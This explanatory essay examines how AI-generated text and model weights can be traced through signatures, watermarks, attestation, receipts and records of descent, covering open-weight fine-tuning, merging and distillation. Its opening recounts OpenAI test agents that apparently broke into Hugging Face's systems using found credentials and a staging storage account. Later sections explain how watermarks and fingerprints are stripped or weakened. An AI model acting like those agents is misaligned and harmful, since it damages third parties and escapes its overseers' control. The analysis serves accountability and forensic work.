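The link came from ordinary forensic traces. After an alert on July 19 about a test run, OpenAI's security team found an account on another company's storage service that the agents had used as a staging area. On July 20, the team found Hugging Face credentials among the files there. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered its own role.

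Matching credentials alone would not have proved that the agents were the intruders, because the agents had found some of the credentials they used on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account, and an unrelated intruder would be unlikely to leave both.

These traces are more like the residues at Birjinni than a signature. Nobody had created them as evidence, and they survived because the agents had to use real accounts and real servers. They identified the organization but not the model. Everyone depended on OpenAI to work out internally which of its models had been running in which tests.

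OpenAI had little reason to falsely incriminate itself, so its announcement is credible on the main point. Finer details deserve more caution, such as which model did most of the damage. It matters to OpenAI's customers and regulators whether that was a product they can buy or a prototype they will never see. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, and its report gives specific examples of what each model did. But the report contains no record that would let an outsider check which weights produced each action.

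The names are also imprecise. The GPT-5.6 Sol in the test ran without the safeguards, standing instructions and review systems of the version on sale, so testing the public service would not reproduce it. "The internal-only research model" belonged to a family of checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different stages of training. On July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family, but on July 29 they found and shut down another checkpoint. Another internal model was active on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, though not in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

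### What each mechanism would have added

Signed weights would not have helped Hugging Face, which had the agents' commands but no weight files to check. OpenAI also had no reason to publish a manifest for a model it didn't intend to release. An internal manifest for every checkpoint could still have helped OpenAI identify exactly which ones it had to find and lock away.

A text watermark might have helped. Commands leave a model little choice of words, but a log of 17,000 events may contain enough scripts, file names and notes to make a weak signal detectable. Hugging Face would have had to ask each company with a detection key to test the material. OpenAI would also have had to keep the watermark on during an internal test for which it had turned off other safeguards. If it hadn't, a negative result would have wrongly suggested that its model wasn't involved.

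An attestation report from the servers running the models could have recorded which weights each server had loaded, if the measured software hashed them. Hugging Face would not have received the report, because it saw only the short-lived environments from which the agents sent their commands, and these were separate from the servers. The hash of a secret model would also have matched no published value. The report would have been useful later to an outside reviewer with access to the checkpoints OpenAI had preserved.

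Signed receipts would have added the most, because they could have tied each output to one checkpoint. A reviewer could then have confirmed how OpenAI divided the actions between its two models. At about 100 bytes each, 17,000 receipts would have taken up less than two megabytes, so storage would not have been an obstacle. However, a receipt covers the model's whole output, and the victim's log might contain only the command that the agent extracted from it. In that case, OpenAI would have had to disclose the full output before anyone could match the command to its receipt.

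Receipts would not have traveled with the commands either, so on July 16 Hugging Face would still have had nothing to inspect. It could have moved faster if AI companies kept searchable hashes of the individual commands their agents issue. Searching by hash fails for a letter that has been edited, but a server's log can record a command exactly as it ran. Hugging Face could have hashed a few long, distinctive commands and asked each company for a match. The search would have missed any commands that scripts rewrote along the way, and it would have worked only with companies that kept these hashes for internal tests as well as for paying customers.

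OpenAI encrypted the prototype after the incident and restricted access to it. A hash of the prototype's weights in a public log would let a future inspector confirm that OpenAI had not replaced the file since recording the hash, but not that the same file was running on July 11. To show that, OpenAI would have needed to record the hash before or during the test, when it did not know anyone would ask.

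## Open-weight models

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models by searching its records. If the agents had run on a downloaded model, no AI company would have had records to search. The only evidence would have been on the computers of whoever ran the model, and that person could have deleted it.

### After the download

Suppose a forger downloads an open-weight model, checks the developer's signature and uses the model on a home computer to write a fake government letter. The signature proves that the weights are the developer's, but the developer signed them before the download, so the signature can't contain any record of what the forger did with them.

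Attestation doesn't fill the gap, because the forger is both operator and customer and can run the model on a computer without a TEE, where it will write the letter just as well.

The marks on the output also fail, because anyone who downloads the weights can choose the software that adds the marks. A hosted service attaches Content Credentials with separate software, and it adds a watermark like Claude's as it chooses each word. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that people who download the weights have full control over how the model picks its words, so they can leave out any watermark added at that stage. Honest users may do so without noticing, by installing a program that has no marking feature. A missing mark therefore hardly lowers the odds that a downloaded model wrote the letter.

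Knowing which model was used may not reveal who used it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes a series of breaches at large South Korean banks in late September and early October. Public reports cited there say the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes weights for anyone to download. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek would have no account or payment record that could identify them.

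### One model and its descendants

People also edit the models they download. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face in early 2025, with more than 200 million downloads.

Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a signed model whose weights have the invented hash 91d4, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as contracts. Changing the weights changes the hash. But LoRA, a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning, can leave the original weights file unchanged and store its adjustments in a small separate file. The original file then still matches the developer's manifest, although the model behaves differently once the software applies the adjustments. An investigator who hashed only the original file would wrongly conclude that the firm was running the original model.

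Next, a hobbyist merges the firm's model with another model of the same design. The simplest method averages each pair of corresponding weights:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *α* *w*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *α*) *w*<sub>2</sub>,

where *α* is the first model's share. If a weight is 0.8 in one model and 0.2 in the other, an equal merge gives 0.5. The merged model can often do what both of its parents could, and nobody has to train it. More than 40,000 merged models are public on Hugging Face, according to Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. After two equal merges in a row with unrelated models, the original's share is only a quarter.

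Someone else quantizes the merged model so that it fits on a laptop. Finally, a company distills the laptop version by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The new model can have a different size and design, and it need not contain any weights copied from the laptop version.

| Version | Invented hash of the weights | How an outsider with the files could check the link to the previous version |
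|---|---|---|
| Original | 91d4 | Not applicable (the developer's manifest lists the hash) |
| Fine-tuned | 6b3f | Compare the two sets of weights, which are usually similar |
| Merged | d208 | Repeat the averaging, given both parents and the exact method |
| Quantized | 47ea | Repeat the conversion, given the software and all its settings |
| Distilled | c915 | No direct check, because the weights need not be similar |

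Whoever modifies an open-weight model decides whether to name the model it was based on. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin. Researchers have developed tests for whether two sets of weights are related, but a forger who keeps the altered weights private won't supply them for testing.

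### How much businesses use downloaded models

Concerned about American companies' use of Chinese models, the committees began investigating in April 2026 and published their report on November 20. Its three examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) on the news site The Record. The three companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The report's first finding is that American businesses already use such models widely, but much of this use "is hard to track".

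According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. That saves money, but it also leaves no invoices or account records at the developer for an investigator to find.

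The committees learned about these models by requesting documents and written answers, holding briefings and reviewing the companies' own test records. They don't seem to have used signatures or attestation reports. Their approach works well when the company is known and willing to cooperate. But the report uses the three companies only as examples, so it doesn't establish what share of American businesses run downloaded models, and a list compiled by asking companies would leave out any that nobody thought to ask.

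### Accusations of distillation

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* on September 8, 2026. In it, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training their models on the outputs of American ones. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, notes that the advisory is specific about which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The agencies describe bulk subscriptions shared between developers, and resellers called "transfer stations" that hid where the requests came from.

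This is evidence about accounts and network traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives more detail on three of the six companies. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. It linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

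If these records are accurate, they are good evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers, but weaker evidence that a particular released model was trained on those answers. Only the company's training records, or someone who saw the training, could establish that directly. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with these companies, supports export controls on chips, and argues in the same article that distillation strengthens the case for those controls. Other American companies observed some of the same behavior on their own platforms, which makes the account evidence more credible.

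The advisory's dates for DeepSeek can't be right as written. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released several versions of its models, so the list may combine different campaigns. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. A company could distill that model on its own servers without opening an account, so the kind of evidence that Anthropic relied on might not exist.

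Researchers have instead looked for evidence in the finished model. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), this is "quite difficult" with that model alone but easier when it can be compared with an earlier version. The test measures how much more likely the later version is than the earlier one to produce the answers of each suspected teacher, meaning a model whose outputs may have been used to train it. For example, if the later version is four times as likely to produce teacher A's answers but only 1.1 times as likely to produce teacher B's, A is the stronger suspect. The earlier version of an open-weight model is often public, so outsiders can run the test.

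The result may still be ambiguous, because the suspected teachers may have been distilled from each other. A student trained on model B's answers could resemble model A if B had learned from A. The method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) allows for this by naming no teacher when the evidence doesn't favor one.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that AI companies and open-source groups commonly distill models and share weights in legitimate work, so proof of distillation would not prove wrongdoing. The agencies accept this and object to the scale, the targeting and the evasion of access rules. Even if a test of the student model could detect distillation perfectly, the main evidence of wrongdoing would still be the account records.

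### Open weights on attested servers

Open weights are the easiest kind to identify when the host cooperates. Anyone can download the released files, hash them and compare the result with the hash in an attestation report. This works even if the developer never signed the release, as long as the checker has an authentic copy. Because thousands of copies are in circulation, the developer also can't replace the file behind a published hash without being noticed.

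A closed model's hash can show outsiders that the weights haven't changed, but they can't open the file it refers to. With open weights, a researcher can test the exact file named in the report for bias or dangerous abilities, or use it to re-run a disputed answer.

Customers have good reason to want this check, because many companies host the same open models. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a host may serve an altered, quantized or distilled version while presenting it as equivalent. A hash would immediately distinguish the model files, but reading the answers may not reveal the difference. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four open models from that of their 8-bit copies. The classifiers were right 48.7 to 51.7 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

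Several companies host open models in TEEs. Chutes' *Private inference* listed 18 models on November 8, 2026. Ten had "TEE" in their names, including versions of Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Google's Gemma. Chutes tells customers not to rely on the name and warns that correctly formatted evidence has not passed attestation until someone verifies it cryptographically. Phala's *Private Inference* offers a signed receipt with every response and a single verifier for its own models and those of six other hosts, including Chutes and NEAR AI.

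These services mainly sell privacy, and neither Chutes nor Phala mentions a hash of the weights when describing its checks. Adding one would be easier for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the weights are already public.

A host's copy may also differ from the developer's for legitimate reasons. The public configuration for NEAR AI's copy of GLM-5.3-Flash, to which Miller links, has a file name that indicates 4-bit weights. If Z.AI, the developer, did not publish that exact file, a customer would need the hash from whoever quantized the weights. Phala sells an altered version called "GLM 5.3 Uncensored". No hash from Z.AI could match those weights, so Phala would have to publish them, or at least a signed hash and an account of how it made them.

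Attested hosting is still rare. Miller estimates that providers using TEEs handle at most 0.5 percent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

### Marks trained into the weights

A developer could try to make the weights produce watermarked text, so that the watermark doesn't depend on the user's software. Scharff and colleagues start from a common watermark in which a secret key labels a quarter of the possible next tokens green and the rest red. The software adds 2.3 to each green token's score, which multiplies its odds by about ten (*e*^2.3 ≈ 10). If one green and one red token are the only plausible choices and would otherwise be equally likely, the model picks the green one about ten times in 11. A detector with the key then checks whether the text has more green tokens than expected by chance.

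The developer moves this preference into the weights by training a copy of the model to reproduce the altered probabilities. The copy is then more likely to generate green tokens, whatever software runs it. This is also a form of distillation, with the watermarked model as the teacher.

Such marks work well on an unaltered model. The detectors that Scharff and colleagues tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recognized about 98 percent of its texts, at a threshold that would flag 1 percent of unmarked texts. After ordinary fine-tuning, they recognized only 15 to 25 percent of texts on the subject of the new training and 28 to 40 percent of other texts. The detection rate for GaussMark, another kind of mark, fell from about 89 to 34 percent after the marked model was merged in equal parts with the unmarked one. In 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues had similarly found that most of the marks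 they tested survived some common changes, but none survived all of them.

Suppose it is equally likely that a text came from a marked model or from somewhere else.

| Share of the model's texts that the detector recognizes | Probability of the marked model after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (unaltered) | 99% | 2% |
| 20% (fine-tuned) | 95% | 45% |

As with Content Credentials, a positive result can be good evidence even when a negative result provides almost none. But a positive result identifies only the model or its family, not who ran it, because anyone could have downloaded the model.

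Scharff and colleagues made the mark survive merging better. During training, they repeatedly averaged the marked model with the unmarked original and adjusted the marked one until the average also favored green tokens. With one common merging method, this raised detection after a merge by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. When they merged two fine-tuned models, the result was easier to detect than either parent, although fine-tuning had already made both parents hard to detect.

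A fingerprint, which is a secret question to which the model has learned an unusual answer, seems to be more durable than a watermark. In the *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) experiments, quantized models kept their fingerprints, as did most models after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. This is consistent with the watermark results, because a fingerprint has to survive in only a few answers, while a watermark has to affect nearly everything the model writes. A fingerprint can therefore help a developer recognize its model behind someone else's service, but it can't show that the model wrote a particular letter. The service's operator can also interfere with the fingerprint. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists filtering, added instructions and merging among the things that can make fingerprints less reliable.

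Some watermarks pass to a distilled model. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for models that send each token through only a few of their many parts, called experts. The experimenters trained ordinary models without experts, called students, on the marked models' text. The detector recognized 79 percent of one student's texts and 81 percent of another's, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 percent for students of unmarked models. A positive result would multiply the odds of distillation from a marked model by nearly 60, which is much stronger evidence than anything in the unmarked text.

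*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a fingerprint that appears only in a teacher model's answers to math problems. A student model acquired the fingerprint when only 50 of its 1,000 training examples were math problems. It gave the fingerprinted response to 57 of 100 test questions, well above the threshold of 22. With no math in its training examples, the student gave the fingerprinted response to none. If a company distilled only the teacher's coding skills, its model might therefore never acquire a math fingerprint.

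None of this helps with answers already collected from an unmarked model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* points out that the owner has to put any such safeguard in place while still in control of the model. Unmarked weights that developers have already released will also stay in circulation.

Developers of open models could reasonably object to a requirement to mark them. The mark changes how the model writes for every user. Someone also has to guard the secret key for years and run the detector, which may be too much for a university group or a volunteer project. Cost is a weaker objection, since Scharff and colleagues marked their model in about six hours on eight GPUs, a small expense for any company that can train one. The strongest objection is that a forger can choose a competitor's unmarked model, so the requirement would mainly burden people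 who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

The House Homeland Security Committee says that someone can strip the safeguards from a capable open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing. To catch a determined forger, a mark would have to survive retraining on that scale, which is a much harder test than the ordinary changes in these experiments.

### Duties for hosts and records of descent

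*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. For provenance, the obvious chokepoints are the hubs that distribute models and the companies that run them for customers.

A hub could require every uploader to sign a model and name its parent model. It often stores both sets of weights, so it could check many of these claims by comparing them. California's duties for such sites begin in January 2027. Companies that run models could also be required to log the hash of the weights behind each service. Either rule would make ordinary business use easier to trace, but people could still share model files privately and run them at home.

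According to Smalley, the House report proposes a standard for model provenance and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. The committees want this mainly to find Chinese models, but the same list would help an investigator trace any model. A useful entry would be a signed statement that the law firm fine-tuned 91d4 to produce 6b3f. If the hobbyist and the person who quantized the model added their own statements, anyone could trace 47ea back to the original release.

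Some of these links would be easy to check, while others would rest on trust. Anyone with both parent models and the exact recipe can repeat a merge to check it. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because small differences between machines build up over a long training run. For a distilled model, the record would have to list the sources of the training data, and a company that had collected answers through fraudulent accounts could omit those answers. Attested training would make the omission harder to hide, but only if the company agreed to use it.

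This paperwork could be a burden for small developers working on weekend projects, though much of it could be automated. Merging and quantizing software already has the parent files and could hash them as it runs. Privacy is a harder problem. A public record might reveal that a hospital had fine-tuned a model on its patients' notes, or identify a dissident who had adapted one for a banned newspaper. Letting people sign under a pseudonym would protect them and still preserve the links between files.

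### Hardware that runs only approved models

Only a restriction in the chip could control which models a forger runs on a home computer. A GPU could be built to load only weights that an approved party had signed. But every fine-tuned, merged or quantized version has a new hash and would need its own signature, so approved parties would have to sign hundreds of thousands of models. If users could sign their own models instead, the forger could too.

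The chip would also have to recognize a model. A GPU multiplies matrices for weather forecasts and video games as well as for language models, and a user could present the weights as ordinary data. Blocking that would mean restricting everything the chip can calculate. Whoever controlled the approvals could then shut out a competitor or stop a researcher from studying an unapproved model, and these harms are large compared with the benefit of tracing a few forged letters. GPUs that people already own would still run any weights.
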